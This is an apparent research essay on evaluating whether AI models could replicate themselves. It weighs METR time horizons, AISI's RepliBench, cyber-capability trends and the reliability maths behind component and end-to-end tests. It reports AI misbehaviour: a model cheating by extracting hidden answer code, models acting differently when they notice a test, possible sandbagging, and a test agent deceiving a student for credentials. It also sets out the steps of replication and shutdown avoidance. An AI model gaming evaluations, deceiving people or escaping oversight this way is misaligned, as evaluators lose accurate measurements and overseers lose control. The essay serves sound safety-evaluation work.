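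### Cheating

Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a bug in the testing environment. METR counts such runs as failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them as cheating. Counting these as failures had a modest effect on the time horizon, but the decision about how to count such runs has become far more important since then.

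| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 50 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 13 h | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11.3 h | over 270 h | about 24 or more |

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also calculated an estimate that excluded the cheating runs, which removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. This estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

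I would not treat either number as a safe bound on replication ability, whether cheating counts as failure or success. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, but it might have succeeded with an honest attempt, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability. That rule may also leave out a relevant skill, since a rogue system could use the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. Counting cheating as success errs in the other direction, because fooling a scoring program will not make a copied model run on its new server.

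### Breaks in the trend

METR assumed in its projection that horizons would keep growing at roughly the rate of the past few years. Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar assumption in January 2026. Her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative. If the reports of a horizon of a working week are right, the leading models reached her 80th percentile in November.

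There is some evidence of an actual break at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data in 2026, and Rodriguez describes the results in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* As of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Its models' scores began to climb more steeply around October 2025, a month before METR published its forecast for OpenAI. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for that.

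A change of this size would have exceeded METR's allowance for error. If OpenAI's doubling time had fallen from four months to two, seven months of growth would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 30 hours, even without using a high-percentile estimate. The Anthropic study also found three internal models that were better than any public model, which supports METR's decision to account for private models in its projection.

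### Benchmark hours and real work

Saturation, cheating and trend breaks can mostly make the time horizon underestimate agents' ability. METR's main reason for reassurance in 2025 was that the horizon overestimates their ability in real work, where they do worse than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides newer data for checking whether that is still true. It estimates how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

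A success rate just under 50% on two-to-four-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of very roughly three hours, while the benchmark horizon at the time was apparently about a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that METR's horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and by a growing margin. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's researchers work with a large private code base and a lot of unwritten knowledge, which METR's self-contained tasks deliberately leave out. A system setting up copies of itself might have to deal with less of both. Still, the data support METR's decision to discount benchmark results when it judged replication.

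They also make the discount hard to apply, because if the difference between benchmark and real performance keeps changing, an evaluator can't measure it once and reuse it for the next model. The difference also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

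## Checking whether the horizon covers the skills replication needs

A single average over many kinds of work can hide large differences between them. Anyone who infers replication ability from METR's time horizon therefore has to ask which kinds of work replication involves and whether METR's tasks include them.

### What METR's tasks sample

The table below lists the abilities in METR's definition of rogue replication, plus getting a copy running, with a rating of how well the tasks used to measure the horizon cover each one. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses the public part of the HCAST task set, gives examples of these tasks: answering questions about scientific papers stored on the machine, building a basic web server, attacking a practice database, and finding small changes to images that fool a classifier.

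| Ability | Do METR's tasks sample it? | What they cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting money | Partly | Programming that someone might pay for | Finding customers, dealing with them, receiving payment |
| Getting computing power | Partly | Exploiting weaknesses in practice systems | Opening accounts, passing identity checks, facing active defenders |
| Getting a copy running | Well | Setting up servers, machine-learning engineering, debugging | Running a full-size language model through hardware failures |
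| Keeping it running | Partly | Diagnosing and repairing faults | Weeks of operation without supervision |
| Avoiding shutdown | Not at all | Nothing direct, though cybersecurity skills would help | Opponents who search for the system and react to it |

These ratings are rough, partly because only 11 of HCAST's 78 task families are public. The best match is getting a copy running, a technical job with a clear result, and the worst is avoiding shutdown. According to METR's January 2026 note, the suite has no tasks involving an extended exchange with a human, so an agent never has to deal with someone who notices what it is doing and changes tactics, or keep a customer happy.

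Real conditions are also messier than METR's tasks, with unclear goals and incomplete information. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeeded less often on the messier tasks they tested than on the cleaner ones, but that improvement on the messier tasks was not obviously slower. The general-competence view requires only that abilities METR doesn't test rise in step with the horizon. An evaluator could then predict those abilities from the horizon after working out how far they lag behind it.

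### How horizons differ between kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tested how far the horizon carries over to other kinds of work. METR took nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find published scores for many leading models. The benchmarks covered software, maths contests, science questions, robotics, self-driving, video understanding and using a computer through its screen.

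Where METR had scores for separate tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted the same kind of curve as in the original paper. Often it had only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to find both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. In those cases, it assumed a steepness of b = 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the model's score.

Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take a person 1 minute, the other half take 16 minutes, and a model scores 50%. With a horizon of 4 minutes, the curve predicts 77% on the short tasks and 23% on the long ones. These average to the model's score of 50%, so the method gives a horizon of 4 minutes. When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the result was usually within 25% of the full calculation and always within a factor of two.

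Horizons for software, competitive programming, maths contests and science questions ranged from 50 minutes to a little over 200, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent operates programs or websites much as a person does, were 40 to 100 times shorter. With the software horizon at about 100 minutes, that meant roughly one to two and a half minutes. Visual computer use is the domain in the study closest to opening an account and renting a server.

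METR suggested that poor tools might explain the gap. The main benchmark here was OSWorld, a set of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer. Its creators examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of them, often after the agent had made a sound plan. But agents also did badly on WebArena, a set of web tasks where they could read each page's structure as text, so clicking may not fully explain the gap.

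The computer-use horizon was growing about as fast as the others and was about two years behind them. An evaluator could estimate it by dividing the software horizon by about 50 if the gap stayed constant, but growth rates varied between domains. Even among the software, maths and science benchmarks, doubling times ranged from two to six months. At those rates, the fastest-growing horizon would be 64 times as long after a year and the slowest 4 times as long. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months.

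METR found that a horizon made little sense for some kinds of work. For example, models did almost as well on questions about hour-long videos as on questions about short ones. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance software jobs with their prices, is more relevant to replication. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 on these jobs was not significantly related to how much they paid. This surprised METR, because the skills seemed close to those in its own tasks, and it recommended tracking how much a model earns instead. So even if a self-copying system supported itself by programming, its horizon would be a poor guide to its income.

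METR called its results for individual benchmarks fairly noisy. It was especially unsure about OSWorld, where it had only overall scores and used the length of demonstrations to estimate human times. The choice of tasks affects the trend even within METR's usual fields. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

### Whether computer use has caught up

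METR's list of its research up to July 2026 includes no repeat of the domain study, so newer evidence has to come from separate benchmarks. Agents have caught up with people on short tasks. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the best model in OSWorld's original evaluation completed 12% of the tasks, while people completed 72%. By July 2026, leading agents were above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, the benchmark's current version.

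Agents are still far behind on longer computer-use tasks. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that imitate professional work and take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent fully completed 20.6% of them. By METR's shortcut, that agent's horizon is very roughly 20 minutes, or about 2.2 doublings below 1.6 hours, assuming that every task takes 1.6 hours and that b is 0.6. METR's software horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at about that time was at least 16 hours, which is at least 48 times as long. On this estimate, computer-use horizons have grown several-fold since 2025, but the ratio of software to computer-use horizons is still within the range that METR found then.

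That estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, because it depends on b. If b were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same score would imply a horizon of about four minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that human time predicted agents' success less well than it does in software. Among the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. Trends from software "transfer only partially" to computer use, according to the paper, because agents also have trouble seeing the screen and interacting with it.

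Agents have particular trouble with unfamiliar programs. In *OSExpert* (2026), they succeeded at most 10% of the time on unfamiliar interfaces and on actions that required fine control. One of the agents was an OpenAI model from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Opening an account on an ordinary website is a short task, more like those in the original OSWorld than those in its successor, so an evaluator in late 2026 shouldn't assume a leading model would fail at it just because computer-use horizons were once a minute or two. Long tasks in unfamiliar programs remain a plausible weak point. These scores don't measure whether an agent could pass an identity check, which requires an acceptable identity as well as the ability to fill in a form.

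### A separate trend for cyberattacks

A system that can't rent computing power might break into other people's machines instead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a time horizon for this kind of work alone, using tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained practice systems. As in METR's method, a task's length is the time an expert needs to complete it, but AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It mainly reports the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) so that results stay comparable over time. Under those conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

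AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a November 2025 estimate that the doubling time was 8 months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that it had been 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

February's estimated doubling time for cyber horizons, 4.7 months, is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated for software from METR's 80% horizons. At the software rate, a horizon becomes about 7 times as long in a year, compared with about 6 times at the February rate and just under 3 times at November's estimate of 8 months. An evaluator who had relied on the software trend would have overestimated a year's growth in cyber ability by a factor of about 2.6 if the November estimate was right, or about 1.2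 if the February estimate was. The February comparison favours the general-competence view, though the two measures overlap because METR's suite also contains cybersecurity tasks.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 make the comparison harder. Including Mythos Preview in METR's data shortens the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4, but the model was well above the trend on AISI's tasks. Cyber ability may have jumped ahead of general ability, in which case a single general number would understate how easily such a model could take over computing power. But by then, both task sets had few tasks left that were hard enough to test these models. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

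Cyber and software horizons can also differ for the same model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which used METR's method with ten security professionals. In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both had a 50% success rate on cyber tasks of about three hours. On METR's scale, their software horizons were about 12 hours and 6.5 hours, respectively. Lyptus set its own token limit, so the gap between cyber and software horizons partly reflects the test conditions. Still, the two models had similar cyber horizons even though their software horizons differed by almost a factor of two.

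A single number may not describe a model's ability well even within one domain. In 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. AISI found that it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on separate tasks, but only the older Claude Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an attack takes many connected steps. Replication also takes many connected steps, so the ranges may be the better comparison.

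Because cyber ability follows a separate trend, an evaluator who forecasts it from a general horizon also has to forecast how the ratio between general and cyber ability will change. AISI revised its own doubling time by almost half in three months, so that ratio is hard to predict. A cyber horizon doesn't cover the last row of the skills table either, because AISI's ranges are small, undefended networks that the model starts with access to. AISI was planning to add active defences.

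### One factor behind most benchmark scores

The strongest evidence against treating each skill separately is that one underlying factor accounts for most of the variation in models' scores. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in *Safetywashing*, and several later analyses have found it too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the data behind the research organisation's Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied a public leaderboard and asked whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything distinct. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the same leaderboard. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed other collections of benchmark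 scores.

| Study | Data | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards in the Capabilities Index data | About half |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | WILD, a large set of benchmark results | Almost 70% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 benchmarks, 156 models | 75% |
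| Zhu | 12 benchmarks, 96 model configurations | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 90% |

None of the benchmarks these studies name is a replication test. A related analysis by Epoch AI, which compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, includes METR's time horizon. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks on different subjects (0.68) as for those on the same subject (0.79).

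One factor leaves between a tenth and a half of the variation unexplained, and some of that is noise. Even a modest unexplained share can make individual predictions quite inaccurate. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work from their average on the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variation, but the typical error was still 0.47 standard deviations, almost half the usual spread between models. Describing each model by three factors instead of one average raised the share explained to 81%. Three factors predicted better with the simple linear methods that fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

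The percentages also depend on how much the models differ. Suppose general ability explains 75% of the variance in replication scores across all models. In a group of similar models whose general ability varies half as widely, the variance due to general ability falls to a quarter of its former size, from 75 to about 19, while the remaining 25 stays the same. General ability then explains only 19 out of 44, or 43%.

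Release dates have a similar effect, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizon, which covers models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the main factor explained 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%. With only 96 configurations, the size of that drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop at all.

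Epoch AI also asks why one factor dominates, which matters for replication. A single deep ability might improve everything at once, so a model that got better at coding would also get better at replication, even without being trained for it. Or developers might train many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but in the second, an ability that nobody wanted to sell could fall behind.

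Epoch AI found a little evidence for the second explanation. After general capability, the next pattern in its data set apart models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The models that showed this pattern most strongly were nearly all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI did not consider it strong evidence.

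Most of the skills replication needs would improve under either explanation, since customers want agents that can set up servers, repair software and use websites. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI has seen fast increases in self-replication capabilities, which either explanation could account for. The explanations differ most on avoiding shutdown, because companies have little reason to train a model to hide from the people trying to switch it off. METR's tasks don't sample this ability, so a high horizon is weaker evidence of it than of the other skills.

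### The reliability that survival requires

A 50% or 80% time horizon describes a success rate that would be far too low for many of the chores involved in staying online. For example, a copy might have to complete one essential chore a day for 30 days, with a single failure ending its run.

| Success rate on each chore | Chance of surviving 30 days |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a billion |
| 80% | 0.1% |
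| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

An evaluator would therefore want to know the model's 99% horizon, but current task sets can't measure it. In METR's January 2026 note, the author estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, since a smaller or more uniform set could easily miss the kind of task the model fails. Almost all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were impossible because of design mistakes, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

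Extending METR's curve to 99% reliability can't replace measuring the 99% horizon directly. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 5 minutes if b = 0.6 and about 40 minutes if b = 1. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and, as the METR note points out, are not fully independent estimates.

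A system is much more likely to survive if it can recover from most of its failures. If it fails 5% of its daily chores but recovers from nine failures in ten, only 0.5% of the chores end its run, and its chance of surviving 30 days rises from 21% to 86%. Having several copies also helps. If ten copies each have a 21% chance and fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 91%, and the survivor could then replace the others.

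But copies of the same model may not fail independently. If the model always fails at an essential chore, all ten copies will fail at it, and evaluators can't tell from the horizon whether such a chore exists.

Evaluators can use a dedicated test to look for such a chore directly, and a few runs are often enough to find one. Showing high reliability takes far more runs. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time on one step, evaluators would need about 300 runs without a failure. Repeating one step is less work than inventing 300 different tasks, but doing so under fixed conditions won't reproduce the unexpected problems of a month online. AISI's published results for its cyber ranges are based on ten attempts, which is too few to establish much about reliability. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of 74%. A copy that succeeded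 at its daily chore at that rate, with no way to recover from a failure, would have about one chance in 8,000 of lasting 30 days.

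## Testing the parts of replication separately

Component tests can identify a step that a model always fails. They are cheaper and safer than having the model copy itself from start to finish, and they can show how it would do on a late step when it can't yet get past an earlier one. But they produce separate scores, and it takes some care to work out what those scores imply about the whole sequence.

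### Building a component suite

Designers begin by listing the steps. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups its replication tasks under four headings: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. It treats getting money as an early stage. Any such list is a guess about how replication would happen. A system whose weights have already leaked can skip the first step, and one that breaks into other people's machines may not need money.

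Designers may also leave out a step that most systems would need. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) built five tasks, from simple file copying to placing a copy in a neighbouring virtual environment. They did not test whether systems could get money and computing power because this was too complex to simulate.

Next, designers write the tasks. Kinniment and colleagues wanted every task to be easier than replication, so that widespread failure would be evidence that an agent couldn't replicate. They also wanted the tasks to involve different obstacles. For example, agents in 2023 often failed to create accounts with online services. If every task had started with that step, every score would have stayed near zero until models learned it, and then all the scores might have jumped at once. So a few tasks tested account creation, and in most of the others the agent received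 a working account at the start. This lets evaluators test later steps, but passing one doesn't show that the agent could have reached it unaided.

Each task also needs a pass criterion. In the 2023 suite, a human judge followed written rules. For example, when the task was to list the ten most-read BBC articles, any correct headline from the news homepage earned partial credit. Other designers set milestones, or checkpoints within a task, so that evaluators can distinguish an agent that failed at the last moment from one that never got started. But milestones are based on a particular route, so an agent that completes the task another way may miss some of them.

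Designers also have to decide whether a milestone should measure ability or willingness. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), agents work in a close imitation of a company's computing cluster, with ordinary goals such as balancing the load between machines. One milestone is forming an intention to replicate, and the next is creating a working replica. An agent that misses the first may still be able to replicate, so evaluators who want to measure ability alone should tell the agent to copy itself.

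Some suites then merge everything into one number, which can hide what evaluators most need to know. Raizada and colleagues combined success with speed, resource use and how easily a monitor noticed the agent. Under their formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and scored 7.6 out of 100, while GPT-5 passed two and scored 32.5. The explanation they give is that Gemini 2.5 Pro was slow and went over budget on two tasks. That may be worth knowing, but an evaluator who saw only the final scores would draw the wrong conclusion about which model could complete the steps. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also have identical scores to two decimal places, although they passed two and five tasks respectively. The paper doesn't explain this, which makes the scores harder to trust.)

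The choice of environment involves the clearest trade-off between realism and safety. ARC Evals ran its agents largely on the live internet, where they met real obstacles, such as a security check on a hosting company's sign-up page that deterred one agent. But a live agent can affect real people, so human overseers reviewed many actions before they took effect, redirected messages and sometimes played the recipient. This oversight is slow, and a person pretending to be fooled may be more or less cooperative than a real target. In a simulation, evaluators can repeat a task hundreds of times under the same conditions with no risk to outsiders, but the system will face only the obstacles the designers thought to include.

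Finally, evaluators decide how many attempts to allow and how to count them. In 2023, each agent tried each task once. AISI usually runs each task ten times and reports the average. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The average is the better guide to steps where one failure would be final, for example because it could alert a fraud team. The chance of at least one success is more relevant when a system could quietly repeat a step until it worked.

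### What three suites found

In the ARC Evals suite, four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, each attempted twelve tasks. Only nine of the 48 runs completed the task, all on four simple ones: finding a password in a file system, making a phone call through an online service, listing news headlines and looking up a fact on Wikipedia. Three more runs earned partial credit. One task, installing an open-source language model on a rented server, comes close to what a self-copying system must do. In the best attempt at it, the agent rented a large server and downloaded the relevant code but got no further.

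Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these four agents were far from capable of ARA, since they failed at tasks considerably easier than replicating in the world. But they warned that this result gave no good assurance about the next generation of models (for example, models trained with about a hundred times more effective computing power) unless somebody also tested those models during training.

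One reason they gave for this was that harnesses were new and likely to improve quickly. Further training could also help, even if it had nothing to do with replication. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more of their tasks than an earlier version, after training meant to make it more helpful and less harmful. They also knew of no evidence that scores on this kind of test rise smoothly as models grow. Their own results can't establish a trend, because they had only a dozen tasks, most of which every agent failed.

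Google's first report on its Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), found that agents were not close to succeeding on most tasks testing "self-proliferation", Google DeepMind's name for replication. In 2024, Mary Phuong and her colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method for measuring progress even when every model fails. It divides tasks into milestones and measures how much help an expert would have to give before the agent could finish. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports results for three models on ten challenges.

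| Model | Completed end to end | Every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert help needed for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 (36%) | 13,026 bits |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 12,462 bits |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11,046 bits |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Telling an agent which of eight equally plausible actions to take provides three bits. An agent that needs fewer bits of help is closer to finishing the task alone.

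DeepMind could not have measured progress from the end-to-end column, because Gemma 2 27B could not complete even the easiest challenge, setting up a Bitcoin wallet. The other columns do show progress, but in different amounts. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed over 50% more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra but needed only 15% less help. This may be because it gained milestones where little help was needed and remained stuck on the parts that needed the most. If so, an evaluator who looked only at milestones might think the model was closer to replicating than it was. The amount of help needed is also relevant to misuse, since a human accomplice could provide it.

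AISI's results show much faster progress. On 11 of the 20 tasks in its RepliBench suite, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models averaged above 60%. AISI doesn't name the models. Its margins of error are fairly wide because it calculates them from how much success rates vary between tasks, and there are only 11 tasks. If the standard deviation between tasks were 40 percentage points, the standard error of the average would be about 12 points. The rise from 5% to 60% is far larger than that, but a difference of ten points between two models could easily come from the choice of tasks.

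The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to replicate onto computing power and keep their access to it. Press coverage in Transformer blurred this result by describing one of the weak points as accessing a new computing resource, which sounds like renting a server, something the models did better at. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed at replication in real-world conditions. However, its data only cover models released by October 2025, and general scores have risen a great deal since then, so newer models may no longer struggle with the same steps.

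### From separate scores to the whole sequence

If a system has to complete every step, and its success on one step is independent of its success on the others, the chance of completing the sequence is the product of the separate chances:

P(whole) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Four steps at 80% give 0.8⁴, or 41%. Ten steps at 90% give 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

| Success on each step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps |
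|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 19% |
| 98% | 92% | 82% | 52% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 72% |

In long sequences, tiny differences between steps matter a great deal. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives an example from AISI's cyber ranges. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If the steps were equally hard and independent, these results would correspond to success rates of about 98.4% and 96.3% per step. An evaluator who tested one such step ten times would probably see nine or ten successes from either model and have no way to tell them apart, even though one was twice as likely to finish. (With ten attempts each, the difference on the full range could itself be partly luck.)

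The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. On a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded only 3 times in 10, equivalent to about 84% per step. Designers also choose where one step ends and the next begins. Splitting a step with an 80% success rate into two equally hard halves gives each half a rate of about 89%, though the system is no more capable. Evaluators therefore can't predict success on one suite by taking the average per-step rate from another and raising it to the number of steps.

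An average also doesn't show how scores vary between steps. Suppose a model averages 60% across four required steps. If it succeeds 60% of the time on each, its chance of completing all four is 13%. If it scores 90% on two steps and 30% on the other two, the chance is 7%. If it scores 100% on two steps, 40% on the third and zero on the fourth, the chance is zero. AISI's 60% figure is an average of this kind, so it doesn't mean a model has a 60% chance of replicating, even in AISI's simplified setting.

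All of these calculations assume independence, which is rarely quite true. Without that assumption, the separate rates only put limits on the answer:

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(whole) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

If a system succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time, its rate of completing all four is between 20% and 80%. The rate is 80% if all the failures fall in the same runs. It is 20% if no two failures fall in the same run, because the four 20% failure rates then add up to 80%. For ten steps at 90%, the range is 0% to 90%, which gives almost no information about the overall success rate.

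Shared causes of failure bring the true figure closer to the upper limit. One of the 2023 agents got stuck in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it failed to complete. If a weakness like that affects only some runs, failures cluster in those runs, and the system completes the whole sequence at a higher rate than the product.

Mistakes that carry over from one step to the next have the opposite effect. A component test starts each step from a clean state that the testers have prepared, but in a real sequence each step starts from whatever the previous one left behind. In 2023, one agent had to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up login details. It researched a different person with the same name and used that research to write its message. A separate test of the writing step would have supplied the right facts. Errors like this can make a step's success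 rate lower in the sequence than in isolation, and the true figure can even fall below the lower limit.

Retries and recovery raise the chance of success. If a system succeeds on a step with probability p and repairs a fraction r of its failures, its effective success rate is p + (1 − p)r. With p at 80% and r at 50%, the effective rate is 90%, and the chance of completing four steps rises from 41% to 66%. With r at 80%, the chance of completing all four is 85%. How much a system can repair depends on whether it notices the failure. Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents recovered best after an informative error message and often blamed the wrong cause.

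Agents can't recover from some failures. In a task about keeping itself running, one 2023 agent issued a command that would have shut it down if its real harness had been on that machine. A component test would record this as one failed step, but it would have ended a real attempt.

In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone in two challenges but finished neither end to end. Two cases are too few to show that combining the steps caused extra failures, because a model that passes each milestone only some of the time will often fail the full run by chance. In AISI's biology tests, models could similarly retrieve the parts of a DNA design but sometimes put them in the wrong order.

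*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates a better way to study this. In one task, an agent tries to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but each measurement of a block's height contains random error. The researchers first test how accurately the agent can estimate the height of a single block. They then simulate how well an agent with that accuracy would do if it used its ability fully, and compare the prediction with the towers the agent actually builds. Evaluators could do the same for replication, though they would still need to run the whole sequence. If a system completed it less often than its separate scores predicted, they would know that the loss came from combining the steps.

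### Finding the step that blocks the system

Component tests can show evaluators the upper limit on how often a system completes the whole sequence, even if they can't give an exact figure. If every step is required and the system succeeds at the weakest one 5% of the time, it can't complete the sequence more than 5% of the time without retries, outside help or a route around that step. This limit holds whether or not success at one step is independent of success at the others. A time horizon can't provide this limit because it is an average.

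In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that models were better at obtaining the resources for a copy than at getting the copy running. An evaluator reasoning from a long METR horizon might have expected the opposite, because METR's tasks cover server setup better than getting money or computing power. AISI's result could be due to its simplified tasks, which may make buying computing power easier than it really is. If AISI's ranking is right, though, defenders can't rely on models being unable to rent a server, and should pay more attention to what happens on the server afterwards.

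Once evaluators have found a weak step, they know to watch for progress on it. The model that scores 90% on two steps and 30% on two others has a 7.3% chance of completing the sequence, assuming the steps are independent. Raising one of its 90% scores to 100% would increase that chance to 8.1%, while raising one of its 30% scores to 60% would double it to 14.6%. The first change might still look more impressive because it produces a perfect score.

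### How component scores mislead

AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate. The benchmark's tasks are simplified versions of the real steps, and a real system would also have to remain undetected throughout. The risk of detection is hard to test in parts because it builds up over the whole sequence. If each of ten actions independently had a 5% chance of alerting someone, each would look fairly safe in a separate test, but the system would get through all ten unnoticed only about 60% of the time.

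Leaving steps out of a suite also makes a system look more capable than it is. Suppose a suite measures four steps at 80% and omits a fifth that succeeds 10% of the time. Assuming the steps are independent, the evaluator would calculate a 41% chance of completing the whole sequence, when the true figure is 4%. It is especially easy to miss the ability to recognise when a strategy has failed and switch to another, which is part of the definition of ARA. This ability matters most between steps, so short, separate tasks reveal little about whether a system has it.

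Other problems make systems look less capable than they are. AISI acknowledges that it uses less computing power per attempt than it could, often can't train models further, and doesn't always build a custom harness. When AISI spent two weeks improving an agent's harness for cyber tasks, the same model's score rose by almost ten percentage points.

Refusals are an even larger problem, because they compound across a sequence just as failures do. A model that could complete each of four steps 80% of the time but refuses half of all requests would score 40% on each step if evaluators counted refusals as failures. They would then calculate a 2.6% chance of completing the sequence instead of 41%. Evaluators can learn something from this difference about the model as its developer released it, but very little about what the same weights could do after a theft. AISI notes that anyone can cheaply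 remove trained refusals from open-weight models.

Refusals might explain why GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each passed only two of SOCK's five tasks, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, but Raizada and colleagues don't report how often models refused. ARC Evals avoided this ambiguity by overriding refusals. Evaluators who prefer not to intervene can count refusals separately and calculate the success rate from the remaining attempts.

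A model could still fail on purpose without saying so. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. AISI acknowledges that its monitor could miss sandbagging that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

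## Running replication from start to finish

Scores on the separate steps put only loose limits on how often a system would complete the whole sequence. An end-to-end test measures that rate directly, because the system has to start each step from the results of its previous one. AISI's RepliBench suite already included a similar task, Recursive Replication, in which an agent deploys copies of itself across a network of machines and the copies then have to do the same. The task is in the part of the suite where the leading models of 2025 did worst.

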